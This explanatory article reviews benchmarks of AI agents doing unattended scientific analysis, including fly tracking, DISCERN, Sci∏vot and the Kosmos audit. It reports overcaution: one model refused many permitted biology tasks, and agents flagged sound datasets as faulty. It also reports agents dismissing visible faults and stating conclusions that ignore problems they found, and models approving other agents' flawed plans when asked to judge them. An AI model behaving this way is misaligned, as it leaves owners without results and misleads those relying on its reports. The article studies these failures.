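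Body tracking is the most obvious possible cause of the failures, since every later stage uses it. To test this, the researchers replaced the agents' tracks with correct ones in the six runs that had full instructions. The final comparison still failed in all six. They then supplied correct inputs from every earlier stage, to test only the agents' final statistical code. Three of the six runs passed. The share of strains with correct results rose from 47% to 93% for Claude Code and from 30% to 83% for Codex.

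Most of the damage therefore came from bad inputs that built up over several stages, and better tracking alone would not have repaired it. Claude Code may also have done slightly worse on the final stage than when it did that stage alone and got every strain right, but the evidence is weak because the difference is only two passes out of three versus three out of three.

Inherited errors can't explain all the failures, because the researchers graded registration, keypoint tracking and walking classification independently of the earlier stages. Passes on those three fell from 16 of 18 when agents did each stage alone to 5 of 18 in the full analysis. The p^n calculation for long jobs assumes that an agent does each step as well in a long job as in a short one, and these agents didn't. Nearly half of the keypoint and walking models they submitted broke the required file format and couldn't be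 graded. Claude Code also trained its keypoint models for less time, and Codex didn't train on altered copies of the images, a standard step it had used every time it did the stage alone.

The agents had 24 hours, but with full instructions Claude Code used only about five on average and Codex about one. Both also wrote less than half as much text and code as they did when working on the seven stages separately. Horstmann and colleagues attribute the decline to trouble managing a long task and finding details in long instructions.

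### Iterating with and without a score

For keypoint tracking, the agents had labelled images, a formula for the error and a target of 1.7 pixels. They could train a model, measure its error, change something and measure again. For body tracking, the instructions described how the researchers would measure errors, but the agents had no correct positions to measure against.

Horstmann and colleagues saved a copy of the code after each substantial change and graded every version, so they could tell whether the agent's changes had helped:

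| | Keypoint tracking | Body tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least two versions | 11 | 8 |
| Submitted a version worse than their best | 2 | 6 |
| Submitted a version worse than their first | 0 | 4 |

In body tracking, half the runs ended with a worse analysis than they started with, about as many as random changes would produce. In several of those runs, the agent had already written a better version and then replaced it.

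Body tracking may also be harder, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the missing score was responsible. An early draft of the keypoint task provides better evidence. It didn't say how the researchers would judge success, and agents' solutions tended to be poor. After the researchers added the error measure and a target, agents referred to the target in their reasoning and checked their progress against it. The task and data were otherwise much the same, though the researchers give no figures for the earlier draft.

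A score is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing a stage. Feature computation had no score, but it came with written equations, and an agent that translated them correctly would pass. Gait segmentation had an error formula and a few labelled examples, yet only two runs passed. The score seems to affect whether a second or tenth attempt improves on the first. An agent without one has to get the analysis right early or recognise its own mistakes.

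### What agents did with images

A scientist without a score would look at the output, and agents tried this too. The researchers grouped each series of image views that addressed one question, then sorted the results into five outcomes. Suppose an agent draws its tracked positions over a video frame:

- Improved: it sees that the marks sit beside the flies, finds the cause and fixes it.
- Neutral: the marks are in the right place, and it carries on.
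- Mistargeted: it wants to know whether two flies have swapped identities, but a single frame can't show that.
- Latent miss: the marks are clearly off, but it misreads the picture and doesn't recognise the fault.
- Dismissed: it sees that the marks are off and decides that this doesn't matter.

Mistargeted views, latent misses and dismissals were all common. Together they outnumbered improvements in every task where agents looked at images.

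In one latent miss, GPT-5.4 was cutting out pictures of single flies and rotating them to point the same way, as its keypoint model required. A bug in the rotation code left the flies visibly crooked. The agent looked at one picture and seemed to notice the poor alignment, but blamed the wings for confusing its estimate of the fly's direction. It changed the code to focus on the darker parts of the body and looked again. The fly was just as crooked, but the agent called the result acceptable and went on to train the model.

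The categories overlap here, since an agent that tries to straighten a crooked picture and then accepts it still crooked could also count as dismissing the problem. Either way, looking at the picture didn't lead to a repair. The agents in Terminus-2 couldn't view images, yet Opus 4.6 did better at body tracking there than in Claude Code, and it produced the only two passes in gait segmentation.

Agents also didn't always look at their results when they could. In one run, Claude Code never drew its results over the video, and it submitted a tracker that placed every real fly slightly off its true position and often marked flies that weren't there.

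### Misjudged running times

Deciding whether to wait for a slow program also takes judgement, and agents were inconsistent at it. In four cases, an agent stopped a training run after claiming it had run for 13 to 42 times as long as it actually had.

In the worst case, Opus 4.6 started training a model and checked on it 11 minutes later. The list of running programs showed 458 minutes, which was processor time summed across all cores (42 cores working for 11 minutes would give about that number). The agent concluded that the training had taken 7.6 hours, stopped it and started again. A person who had started the job 11 minutes earlier would have known that it could not have been running for 7.6 hours.

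Horstmann and colleagues also criticise a GPT-5.4 run in which the agent abandoned one model after three rounds of training because it had "plateaued", then gave more time to another that began with a larger error. This example is less convincing, because by its third round the new model had an error of 5.0 pixels, compared with 6.6 for the old one, so it was reasonable to continue training it. The agent may still have given up on the old model too soon.

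### Did the agents lack biological knowledge?

The agents' handling of gait suggests that ignorance of biology wasn't their main problem. The instructions defined the two phases of a step only as the foot being on the ground or in the air, and gave no rule for using the tracked points to tell them apart. In 8 of 12 runs, the agent worked out that the leg tip should move backwards relative to the body while the foot is planted and the body pushes forward, and forwards while the leg swings. Ten of the 12 final programs used this by measuring movement along the fly's body axis. The agents also understood the anatomical names for the tracked points without explanation.

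Claude Code also managed some of the work sensibly. In all six of its complete runs, it started a slow job in the background and worked on another part of the pipeline while that job ran.

Despite these strengths, few of the gait programs passed, though several came close enough to pass under the looser tolerance. An agent can know how a fly walks but not notice that its program has put the legs in the wrong place.

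### Newer models and other data

The study covers one pipeline, three runs per set-up and two models that their makers have since replaced. Horstmann and colleagues expect similar results in any job that combines large datasets, many stages, high precision and checking by eye, but they tested only flies. They have released their code, but nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer models.

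The closest available evidence is *Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026), by a researcher from the fly study and a colleague. Agents had to convert recordings of mouse brain activity from eight published papers into a common format. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 produced usable files in all 48 runs, but only 11 runs matched the experts' version on every measure. That standard rejects some valid alternatives, so the true success rate may be higher. The researchers then tried Opus 5, GPT-5.6, different instructions and another scaffold. These changes could improve the results, but no combination eliminated the end-to-end failures.

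A score can also mislead. In one of the mouse runs, Claude Code divided the recordings into such long time slices that it lost much of the change in brain activity. The simplified data were easier to predict from, so the run scored higher than the experts' version. Zhang and Branson found that other agents couldn't reliably catch errors in the conversions without the experts' solution to compare against.

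Results on microscope images were closer to those on body tracking. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 16 tasks from published biology studies. Agents did well on routine two-dimensional images, but on some tasks with three-dimensional images or images taken over time, no agent scored above 0.19 out of 1. Stronger models and detailed expert instructions didn't close the gap. An AI judge graded each run's methods and quality checks against an expert's list, but neither that grade nor the time spent distinguished correct runs from wrong ones. A biologist without the true answer would therefore have had little basis for telling which runs were correct.

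### Exploratory tasks in scientific software

*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark of 119 programming tasks from scientific software in 20 fields, seems at first to contradict the fly study. In 52 tasks, the agent is given a confirmed bug report and must fix the defect. In 49 exploratory tasks, it sees a strange result, such as a biased measurement, and must find the cause. The other 18 require it to connect several parts of a program. An agent passes a task only if its code passes every hidden test.

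| Agent's model | Known defect | Exploratory | Integration | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.5% | 65.3% | 27.8% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.9% | 57.1% | 44.4% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.6% | 46.9% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 44.9% | 38.9% | 35.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.3% | 46.9% | 33.3% | 31.9% |
| Nex N2 | 11.5% | 36.7% | 27.8% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 19.2% | 26.5% | 27.8% | 23.5% |
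| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.8% | 24.5% | 11.1% | 14.3% |

All eight agents scored higher on the exploratory tasks than on the known defects, about twice as high on average. In an exploratory task the cause is unknown, but the agent can still test a solution, because the task comes with some visible tests and a program that reproduces the strange result. Body tracking offered no such check. The two groups of tasks also come from different sources and may differ in difficulty, so the scores don't show that agents are better at exploring than at repairing.

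The visible tests were much easier to pass than the hidden ones. Opus 5 scored 96.6% on the visible tests, but its code passed every hidden test in fewer than half the tasks. Xu and colleagues attributed 24 of its 62 failures to a wrong or incomplete scientific idea. Poor exploration or patching the symptom accounted for only two, compared with 13 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Giving agents relevant scientific material didn't reliably help. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol at a lower reasoning setting on 91 tasks, with and without extra material such as equations, excerpts from papers and expert advice. It solved 33 tasks without the material and 29 with it, while DeepSeek-V4-flash improved from 15 to 21 with the material. Differences this small could come from ordinary variation between runs, but some of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggested that it had settled on the supplied explanation too early.

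Agents also struggle with scientific work that can be graded objectively. Terminal-Bench, a project that tests agents on computer tasks, released 70 scientific workflows in August, all graded by reproducible tests. Opus 5 completed 30.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4% and Claude Fable 5 21.4%. Reviewers deliberately chose tasks that the latest models couldn't solve easily, so these figures are a poor guide to how often agents would succeed at typical research work.

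### When agents write their own tests

An agent with no score could try to make one by writing its own tests. Programming is the best place to try this. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents add features to software over several stages and graded each stage with hidden tests. When an agent finished a stage with its own tests passing, the new feature passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. If the previous stage had failed, the rate fell to 24.5%. Only a small share of the failures came from mismatched names or data types, which stopped the hidden tests from running.

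The same problem appears in engineering simulations. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that wrote programs for finite element analysis, a method for calculating things like the stress in a bridge. The programs passed the agents' own checks but failed an independent evaluation.

A mistaken assumption can end up in both the code and the test. If an agent thinks that a fly's head is its tail, it may write a tracker that points every fly backwards and a test that expects this. Running the test more often won't reveal the error. In *FeatureArc*, agents failed to notice earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest models in the study, used about 15% of its tool calls to test whether the previous stage had passed.

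## Do agents notice bad data and draw sound conclusions?

The biologist's agent was given files in which plate 7 was already dim. An agent given faulty data has to notice the fault, work out its cause, choose a remedy, and then claim only what the remaining data support. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on these steps by planting known faults in real biological data. The agents rarely missed a planted fault completely, but they also doubted most of the sound datasets and didn't always adjust their conclusions when they found a problem.

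### Planted faults and sound data

DISCERN, a benchmark from September, has 203 tasks based on public datasets from eight areas of the life sciences, such as genetics, gene activity in single cells and protein stability. The tasks come in three levels:

| Level | What the agent must do | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data integrity | Decide whether a dataset is fit to use, and deal with any fault | 64 with a planted fault, 8 clean, 7 that look odd but are sound |
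| 2. Analysis | Run an analysis and make sure the result is valid | 78 with a trap, 24 clean |
| 3. Hypotheses | Explain a set of results, or say why they don't justify a hypothesis | 14 with results that contradict textbook expectations, 8 ordinary |

DISCERN gives agents the same instructions for the faulty and clean versions, so the wording doesn't reveal which one they have, and an agent that calls everything suspicious loses marks on the clean data. Each level starts from material the researchers prepared, so a mistake at level 1 can't affect level 2. In that respect DISCERN is easier than a real project. In the fly study, mistakes carried over from earlier steps caused most of the damage.

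At level 1, an agent scores higher for diagnosing a fault than for only noticing it, and higher still for acting on it. The level 2 score is the average of four marks: whether the numbers are right, and whether the agent recognised the problem, used a suitable method, and drew conclusions that reflect the limits of the result.

### A default setting that gives the wrong answer

In one level 2 task, the agent gets sequencing data from a line of human cells and has to map the regions marked with H3K27me3. This chemical mark helps to switch genes off. Cells attach it to histones, the proteins that DNA winds around, and it typically covers long stretches of DNA.

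MACS3, a standard program for this job, detects narrow peaks by default, which suits marks that sit at precise spots. H3K27me3 covers long stretches of DNA, and the default mode breaks them into fragments totalling 3.4 million DNA letters. The correct broad mode finds 6.4 million, in 19,352 regions. The default therefore misses nearly half of the marked DNA, but the program finishes without an error and its output looks complete. Only someone who knows how this mark behaves would think to change the setting.

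GPT-5.6 Sol chose the broad mode, warned about the default and reported 6.43 million letters. It scored 87.1 out of 100, losing half the marks for its conclusions after a person reviewed the run. Claude Opus 5 also chose the broad mode and pointed out the same problem, but it didn't catch that its total of 28.2 million letters was more than four times the right answer. It scored 50.

Agents can also produce a meaningless result when a task contains no planted flaw. In one such task, on linking genes to disease, GLM-5.2 and GPT-4.1 ran software that returned a normal-looking table, although the calculation had used none of the genetic data it needed.

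The histone instructions told agents to verify their output before trusting it. The biologist's brief contained no such reminder, so agents may check less in ordinary use. Even in DISCERN they didn't check much. By a keyword count, verification made up between 2.7% and 11.4% of the code blocks they ran, depending on the model.

### What the scores mean

| Model | Overall | Data integrity | Analysis | Hypotheses | Hypotheses proposed |
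|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.1 | 86.1 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 1 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.8 | 80.1 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 4 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 85.3 | 81.7 | 63.0 | 17 of 21 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 75.4 | 69.1 | 16 of 21 |
| GLM-5.3 | 70.5 | 83.5 | 65.5 | 71.1 | 15 of 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.8 | 73.0 | 70.4 | 63.1 | 14 of 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.4 | 70.9 | 62.1 | 58.4 | 12 of 22 |
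| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 36.4 | 36.0 | 51.0 | 15 of 22 |

Across all eight models, agents earned perfect scores in 60.8% of evaluations at level 1, 34.2% at level 2 and 0.6% at level 3. Agents still averaged about 65 at level 3, where a perfect score is extremely hard to get. A perfect score requires full marks for fidelity to the evidence, for five aspects of scientific reasoning, and for novelty. Full marks for novelty require a strong explanation, an experiment that could distinguish it from the alternatives, and a defensible relation to earlier work.

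An agent that declines to propose a hypothesis can score at most 83.3, even if declining is the right decision. Agents declined in 78 of the 172 evaluations that counted, so none of those could be perfect. The 0.6% is a single evaluation, in which Opus 5 explained why a mutation expected to make a protein less stable had made it more stable. The reviewers, which in this benchmark are other AI models, objected that the data didn't show the single cavity Opus 5 had proposed. Opus 5 then withdrew that claim and suggested combinations of mutations to test a narrower one.

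The level 2 figure is also strict, because Sol's good answer on the histone task counts as imperfect. The 60.8% at level 1 is the closest of the three figures to an ordinary success rate.

GPT-6 Astra's level 3 score, the highest of the eight models, also needs careful interpretation because the model proposed only one hypothesis in 20 tasks. In 14 of the other 19, it earned partial credit by giving a reason based on the evidence for not proposing one. But it declined every time the results contradicted its expectations, so it may just have a habit of declining. Opus 5 proposed far more hypotheses and scored lower.

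Claude Fable 5 isn't in the ranking because it refused too many tasks. It answered 108 of the 181 tasks at the first two levels and two of the 22 at the third, and it refused four tasks that all eight other models solved perfectly. Safeguards on biology may be the cause, though Huang and colleagues couldn't establish that. A refusal during an overnight job does no damage, but it leaves the owner without results.

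A good overall score is also a poor guide to how well an agent will do on a particular kind of analysis. GLM-5.3 scored 100 for data integrity on protein structures and 3.5 for analysis of gene-editing screens. Huang and colleagues measured how consistently the models ranked across fields, on a scale where 1 means the same order in every field and random orders average about 0.13. Rankings by how much text and code the models used scored 0.89 to 0.95, but rankings by measures of judgement scored only 0.09 to 0.57. A lab would therefore need to test an agent on the kind of data it works with.

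### Treating sound data as faulty

Agents overlooked the issue entirely in only 1.4% of 568 evaluations on level 1 tasks that weren't clean controls. They blamed the wrong cause in 21.7%, diagnosed the issue correctly but didn't act on it in 7.9%, and fully diagnosed and dealt with it in 56.2%.

This is less impressive because agents correctly accepted clean datasets in only 19 of 64 evaluations. Opus 5 accepted five of its eight and GPT-6 Astra only one. Astra still earned about a third of the marks on the seven it didn't accept, which suggests needless caution more than outright rejection. Each model was tested on only eight clean datasets, so the ranking on this measure is very uncertain.

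False alarms matter more in ordinary work than in DISCERN, where most datasets have a fault. Suppose 10 of every 100 datasets that reach a lab are faulty. An agent that questions all 10 faulty datasets and 70% of the 90 sound ones raises 73 alarms, 63 of them false. The owner will probably stop reading the warnings if the agent only writes them, but an agent that responds by deleting data will damage far more datasets than it repairs.

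The task most similar to plate 7 involves gene activity in blood from COVID-19 patients. One patient's sample looks very different from the rest because the patient was severely ill. An agent might mistake this difference for a technical failure and drop the sample, which would remove some of the biology under study. DISCERN has eight tasks in which the agent should either not declare a fault or say that the evidence is inconclusive. Agents diagnosed a problem anyway in 24 of 64 evaluations.

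### Noticing a problem and concluding as before

Identifying a problem in the data doesn't help if the agent's conclusion ignores it. In another DISCERN task, two batches of blood cells contain different mixtures of cell types, but a technical difference between the batches coincides exactly with the difference in cell types. The right conclusion is that the data can't show whether the difference in cell types is biological. An agent could describe the technical problem perfectly in its methods section and still list the difference in cell types as a finding.

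Huang and colleagues found that the agent got only half marks for its conclusions in 126 (29.6%) of the 425 level 2 evaluations in which it got full marks for recognising the problem. The share ranged from 19.4% for Opus 5 to 37.8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was 20.6% for traps in software or procedure, 34.1% for misleading data and 47.2% for statistical traps. The share may be higher for statistical traps because a wrong software setting has an obvious fix, whereas the only remedy for a statistical problem may be to claim less.

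The 29.6% is not exactly a rate of overconfidence, because the mark for conclusions sometimes reflects how the agent handled the analysis, and an agent can lose half the marks without overclaiming. Still, someone who reads only the summary of an unattended run can't assume that it reflects the problems the agent found. It would help to have the agent state, next to each finding, which problems it found and how they changed the claim.

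### How agents treat evidence along the way

DISCERN mostly grades the work agents submit. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines the steps agents take to produce that work, using more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. Some domains, such as running a molecular simulation, require the agent to carry out a known procedure, while others require it to form and test hypotheses. For example, an agent may have to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and watching for colour changes, with only a limited amount of sample.

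Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled steps in the trajectories as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments. It then linked them, for instance connecting a piece of evidence to the hypothesis it contradicts. The researchers searched the resulting diagrams for predefined patterns and counted evidence as ignored if it led to nothing further.

| Pattern | All trajectories | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
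|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored some evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Left a hypothesis untested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Never revised a belief | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

The 68% is the share of trajectories in which the pattern appears at least once, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. An agent that collects 20 pieces of evidence and has a 5% chance of overlooking each will overlook at least one in 64% of runs. Sonnet 4.5 made the most tool calls, which may be why it has the worst figure despite being the best performer of the three. Never revising a belief isn't always a fault, because the first hypothesis may be right.

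The coding method probably inflates the figure as well. Sonnet 4.5 had instructions to leave out any link it was unsure of, and a missing link can make evidence look ignored. Three experts reviewed its work on 25 trajectories and agreed with 95.7% of it, but they were mainly judging the labels and links it had made, so their review was a weak test of whether it had missed any links.

Some individual cases are hard to excuse, though. One agent retrieved a list of 20 possible molecules that included the correct one, but guessed without consulting the list. Another proposed a structure that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, noted that the measurement showed three, and submitted the structure anyway. DISCERN found the same gap between noticing a problem and drawing the right conclusion from it.

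Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated what determines whether a run succeeds. The underlying model's reasoning ability, which they measured with separate test questions, accounted for 41.4% of the variation their statistical model could explain. The environment and the scope of the task accounted for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone won't fix the problem.

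That goes a little further than the data allow, because they compared only two scaffolds, both simple loops that differ mainly in how the model writes its tool requests. A scaffold that blocked any conclusion until the agent had addressed every contrary result might do more. Their view is better supported by a second experiment, in which they gave agents the first steps from an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to help on tasks with a known procedure, but on the chemistry tasks that needed hypotheses or planning, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

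All three models are now old. In DISCERN, GPT-6 Astra scores almost twice as high as GPT-4.1, so current agents may well handle evidence better than these three did.

### Does the reasoning matter if the answer is right?

In Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, study co-author Kevin Jablonka argues that people typically can't trust a scientific result unless they also trust the process behind it. That is too strong for tasks whose results can be checked, since a valid proof is valid however the agent found it. But when nobody can check a result independently, readers have to judge it mostly by the process.

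Agents can also get a result that looks right through reasoning that fails under different conditions. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. This problem occurred in 4 of 20 attempts with the main model and 4 of 8 with two others, and a test that scored only the answer would have passed all eight.

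### Which statements in a report hold up?

An earlier audit checked finished reports by Kosmos, an agent from the company Edison Scientific. Kosmos takes a dataset and a broad research goal and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked scientists to check each of 102 statements from three reports. The scientists couldn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had relied on, so they had to repeat the analysis or search the literature themselves.

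| Kind of statement | Accurate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

More than two in five of the synthesis statements, which interpret the results in light of the literature, were wrong. These statements are often what a reader wants from the report. The audit covered only 19 of them, so their true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. Kosmos's developers also ran the audit themselves and chose the reports, which they call representative.

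In one run, Kosmos got the numbers right but drew an overconfident conclusion from them. Given data on chemicals in the brains of cooled mice, it matched the original scientists' measurements almost perfectly. It then went further and ruled out the idea that the brain was making certain molecules from scratch. But the data recorded only how much of each chemical was present, and ruling out that idea would have required measuring how fast the molecules were being made. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion isn't definitive.

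### Would human scientists do better?

Scientists also throw out good data and overstate their findings. In the fly study, the experts' own feature definitions contained errors that had survived peer review. DISCERN also contained an error: a missing label caused its grading to treat 34 tasks with a planted problem as clean. Fixing this changed 70 task scores and 23 of the 48 averages, each of which covered one model in one field. The researchers found the mistake themselves, but only after producing a set of scores with it.

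None of these studies compared agents with people. Huang and colleagues ran no human baseline, so it is unknown whether a working biologist would score above or below 78.1. Ríos-García and colleagues say that a human practitioner would adapt their reasoning to the task, but they analysed only agents' trajectories. All 102 statements in the audit came from Kosmos, and an audit of papers written by people might also find that interpretations fail more often than measurements.

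A human baseline would matter a great deal for deciding whether an agent should replace a scientist, but less for deciding whether to leave the agent unattended, because a 30% chance that it leaves a known problem out of its conclusion is a serious risk even if people do no better. Scientists' work also gets more checks before publication, from colleagues, reviewers and other labs that try to repeat it. Somebody may act on an unattended agent's report before any of these checks happen.

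A fair comparison with people would have to let them work as they normally do. DISCERN gives the agent only the data and some documentation, and a biologist under the same conditions could not ask anyone about a strange sample.

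## Can agents choose the right next step in a research project?

Each agent in DISCERN received a dataset and an assigned task. In a longer project, somebody has to decide after each result whether to run a bigger experiment, check the measurements, or give up on the idea. A bad choice can waste weeks. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can recognise the better choice, using cases where senior researchers had overruled an agent's decision.

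Over about six months, agents ran 26 of the group's projects entirely on computers, in six fields ranging from robotics to tracking cells in microscope videos. Individual projects ran for weeks to months, with publication as the goal. Keeping the experiments running was easier than choosing useful ones. Senior researchers reviewed the projects several times a day to find work that had stalled or gone in the wrong direction.

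The benchmark, also written SciPIvot (PI stands for principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project), turns their corrections into 248 choices between what the agent was about to do and the senior researcher's alternative. The model under test gets the project's files as they stood just before the correction, including the code, the results and the agent's notes. It scores a point for picking the researcher's plan, so guessing would give 50%.

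### A language model that scored zero

One project studied whether a small language model does better when it passes text through the same layers several times. The agent first needed test questions at several levels of difficulty, including some that the model gets right about half the time. On three groups of coding questions, the model answered 0 out of 480 correctly.

The agent proposed trying the same questions on a model two and a half times as large. It had written in its notes that earlier checks ruled out a grading fault. The senior researcher told it to keep the small model and find more suitable questions.

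A later audit found that the grader was broken. It ran the raw text of each answer instead of extracting the program first, so a correct program could fail if the answer also included a sentence of explanation. A larger model's answers would have gone through the same grader. When the researchers regraded the original answers, 70 of the 480 were right.

The score of zero out of 480 was itself reason to suspect a problem, because a model with just a 1% chance of getting each question right would score zero less than 1% of the time.

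Still, the agent's plan was more reasonable than this suggests. The senior researcher had refused to change models but hadn't found the fault, and the benchmark's "corrected plan" includes a repair that came from the later audit. Even after regrading, the answers didn't cover the missing difficulty levels. The agent may have been right that these questions were too hard for the small model, though its evidence for that was worthless.

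### A cloth with four parameters fixed at zero

Another project was about how the settings of a cloth simulator should change with the fineness of the simulation, so that the cloth keeps moving realistically. The agent began by looking for settings that reproduce recorded motion. The proposal listed six parameters, all positive, but the agent fixed four at zero and searched for the best values of the other two.

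All ten of the agent's best fits landed in the same corner of the permitted range. That often means that a better fit lies outside the range, or that the free parameters are making up for something missing. For example, if a cake recipe is developed with the sugar fixed at zero, the best amount of honey may always be the most allowed. Testing the honey in smaller steps won't reveal that the sugar should not have been fixed at zero, but the agent planned to do roughly the equivalent next.

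Published fits covered only two of the six parameters. The agent had set the other four to zero, although nobody had ever measured them, and carried that choice from run to run. The senior researcher asked the agent to fit all six and keep the two-parameter fit for comparison.

By the time other models read the files, the zeros looked like a rule. Five models judged this case twice each, and they chose the corrected plan in only one of the ten answers. Claude Opus 5 chose the agent's plan both times and described the zeros as a "standing, human-authorized restriction".

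### The models sided with the agent

Each model judged all 248 cases twice, with the order of the plans reversed the second time. The first two columns of results are for medium reasoning effort. The last column shows each model's best result with the files, either at any effort setting or after being asked to reconsider.

| | With project files | Plans only | Best with files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5% | 63.7% | 63.5% |
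| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9% | 58.9% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.1% | 46.8% | 37.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.1% | 54.0% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.2% | 55.8% | 52.0% |
| Average of the five models | 39.2% | 55.8% | |
| Researchers new to the project | 73.4% | | |

The human judges were 13 PhD students and postdocs who had played no part in the projects. Four of the five models did worse than a coin toss at medium effort, systematically preferring the plan that the senior researcher had rejected. In 49 cases, all five models chose the rejected plan both times, while they all chose the corrected plan in only 16.

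### What the scores can support

A score below 50% is weaker evidence against a model than it seems, because the benchmark includes only decisions that a supervisor overruled. A language model had made each of those decisions after looking at the project, so a similar model is likely to choose the same rejected plan and might score worse than chance. The human judges did not have this disadvantage, because nobody had selected the cases for mistakes made by PhD students.

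Sun and colleagues then filtered the cases again. They collected 120 answers per case from the five models under various conditions and, with four exceptions, kept only cases where each plan had received a minimum share of the answers. This removed cases that nearly every model got right as well as cases that nearly every model got wrong. The models' average over all 448 cases would be 66% if the filter had removed 200 cases that they always got right, but 22% if it had removed 200 that they always got wrong. The researchers say that the scores don't measure accuracy on research decisions in general.

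The answer key is also open to question. It reflects the supervisor's view, and the case writer could see how the project later developed. Later progress can show that a correction was useful, but not what the agent's plan would have achieved. The human judges disagreed with the key in 66 cases. In some, the judge was probably wrong, but in others the supervisor may have been wrong or may have had a reason that wasn't in the files.

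Grok 4.6 wrote all the cases, but this doesn't seem to have favoured it, as it came fourth of the five models. In a small pilot on 13 decisions, it also scored below Astra and Opus on the cases it had written. Which model wrote the cases did affect how hard they were, though. When Astra saw only the plans, it scored 53.8% on its own versions of the 13 decisions and 76.9% on Opus's versions. So the ranking of the models is more reliable than the percentages.

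The human judges, who scored 73.4%, could each ask an agent to explain the files and the plans, and nobody tested people without an assistant. The default assistant, GPT-5.6 Terra, had the lowest score of the five models when it worked alone, so the judges evidently didn't just follow its advice. They led Astra's best result by ten points, but allowing for sampling error in the 248 cases, the true gap could be between about 2 and 18 points. With only 13 judges, a few unusually good ones could also have raised the average.

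The results do support the narrower conclusion that when an agent has made a poor research decision, another current model that reads the same files will often approve it, while a researcher with an assistant is more likely to object. This evidence suggests that most of the models tested would do a poor job of supervising another agent's project if a lab left it running unattended. Astra would do better but still miss many of the mistakes.

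### Why the project files made things worse

The models averaged 55.8% when they saw only the two plans and 39.2% when they could also read the project's files. The files should have helped, since a plan is hard to judge without knowing what has already been tried. Four models' scores fell by between 12 and 27 points, and Astra's fell by four, which could be chance.

The most likely reason is that the files mix the results with the agent's explanations of them. In the grading case, Opus accepted the agent's note and wrote that the obstacle was "not an evaluation bug", even though code in the same files contradicted the note. The files also make the agent's plan look like the natural continuation of the work, and Opus used that argument for keeping the cloth parameters at zero.

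Other explanations are possible. Models often do worse with long material, and they had to navigate the files with particular reading tools. Removing the agent's explanations while keeping the code and results would help separate these causes, but Sun and colleagues didn't try it.

The files helped in some cases. In one, a simulated soft surface sank by almost the same amount whether it was set to be very soft or very stiff, because it kept hitting a built-in limit. All ten answers were right with the files, compared with seven without them. Overall, though, even Astra's best score with the files was about the same as its score without them, so it may have relied mostly on a general sense of which plan sounded more sensible.

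The same thing could happen to the biologist. Suppose her agent writes "plate 7 excluded, instrument fault" in its notes. An agent that continues the work the next night will probably treat the fault as established. It would be safer to write "Plate 7 reads 40% low, cause unknown". It is easy to ask an agent to keep observations and guesses apart, but no one has tested whether that would be enough to improve its decisions.

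### Asking the model to think again

More reasoning helped some models a little. Astra's score rose from 57.7% at the lowest effort setting to 63.1% at the highest, while Sol's fell from 36.1% to 29.2%.

Sun and colleagues also asked each model to reconsider its medium-effort answer twice, without telling it whether it was right. In the first review, the models corrected 422 wrong answers and changed 302 right ones to wrong, which raised average accuracy from 39.2% to 44.0%. In the second, they corrected 264 and changed 305 to wrong, and average accuracy fell to 42.3%, a drop small enough that it might be due to chance.

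The first review raised accuracy, but only because the models had more wrong answers than right ones to change. They changed 28% of their wrong answers and 31% of their right ones, and a model that switched answers at random would also have improved. In the second review, they changed 19% of the wrong answers and 28% of the right ones.

In one run of the grading case, Opus first chose the larger model. On review, it acknowledged that it had trusted the agent's note, looked again at the pattern of zeros, and switched to the corrected plan. On the second review it switched back, on the grounds that another set of coding questions had gone through an identical grading process and produced normal scores. The process wasn't identical, because only the code for those other questions trimmed each answer before grading it.

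A simple experiment would have settled the question by checking whether the grader passed an answer known to be correct. The benchmark's rules didn't allow models to run anything, so the models had to decide by reading. A working agent can run such a test, but only if it comes up with the idea, and the agent on the original project was ready to move on without running one.

### Six kinds of research judgement

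Sun and colleagues sorted the 248 cases by the kind of judgement each one needed. Many cases have more than one label.

| Kind of judgement | Cases | What the agent does wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 123 | Starts a costly run before basic checks, or runs an experiment too small to answer the question |
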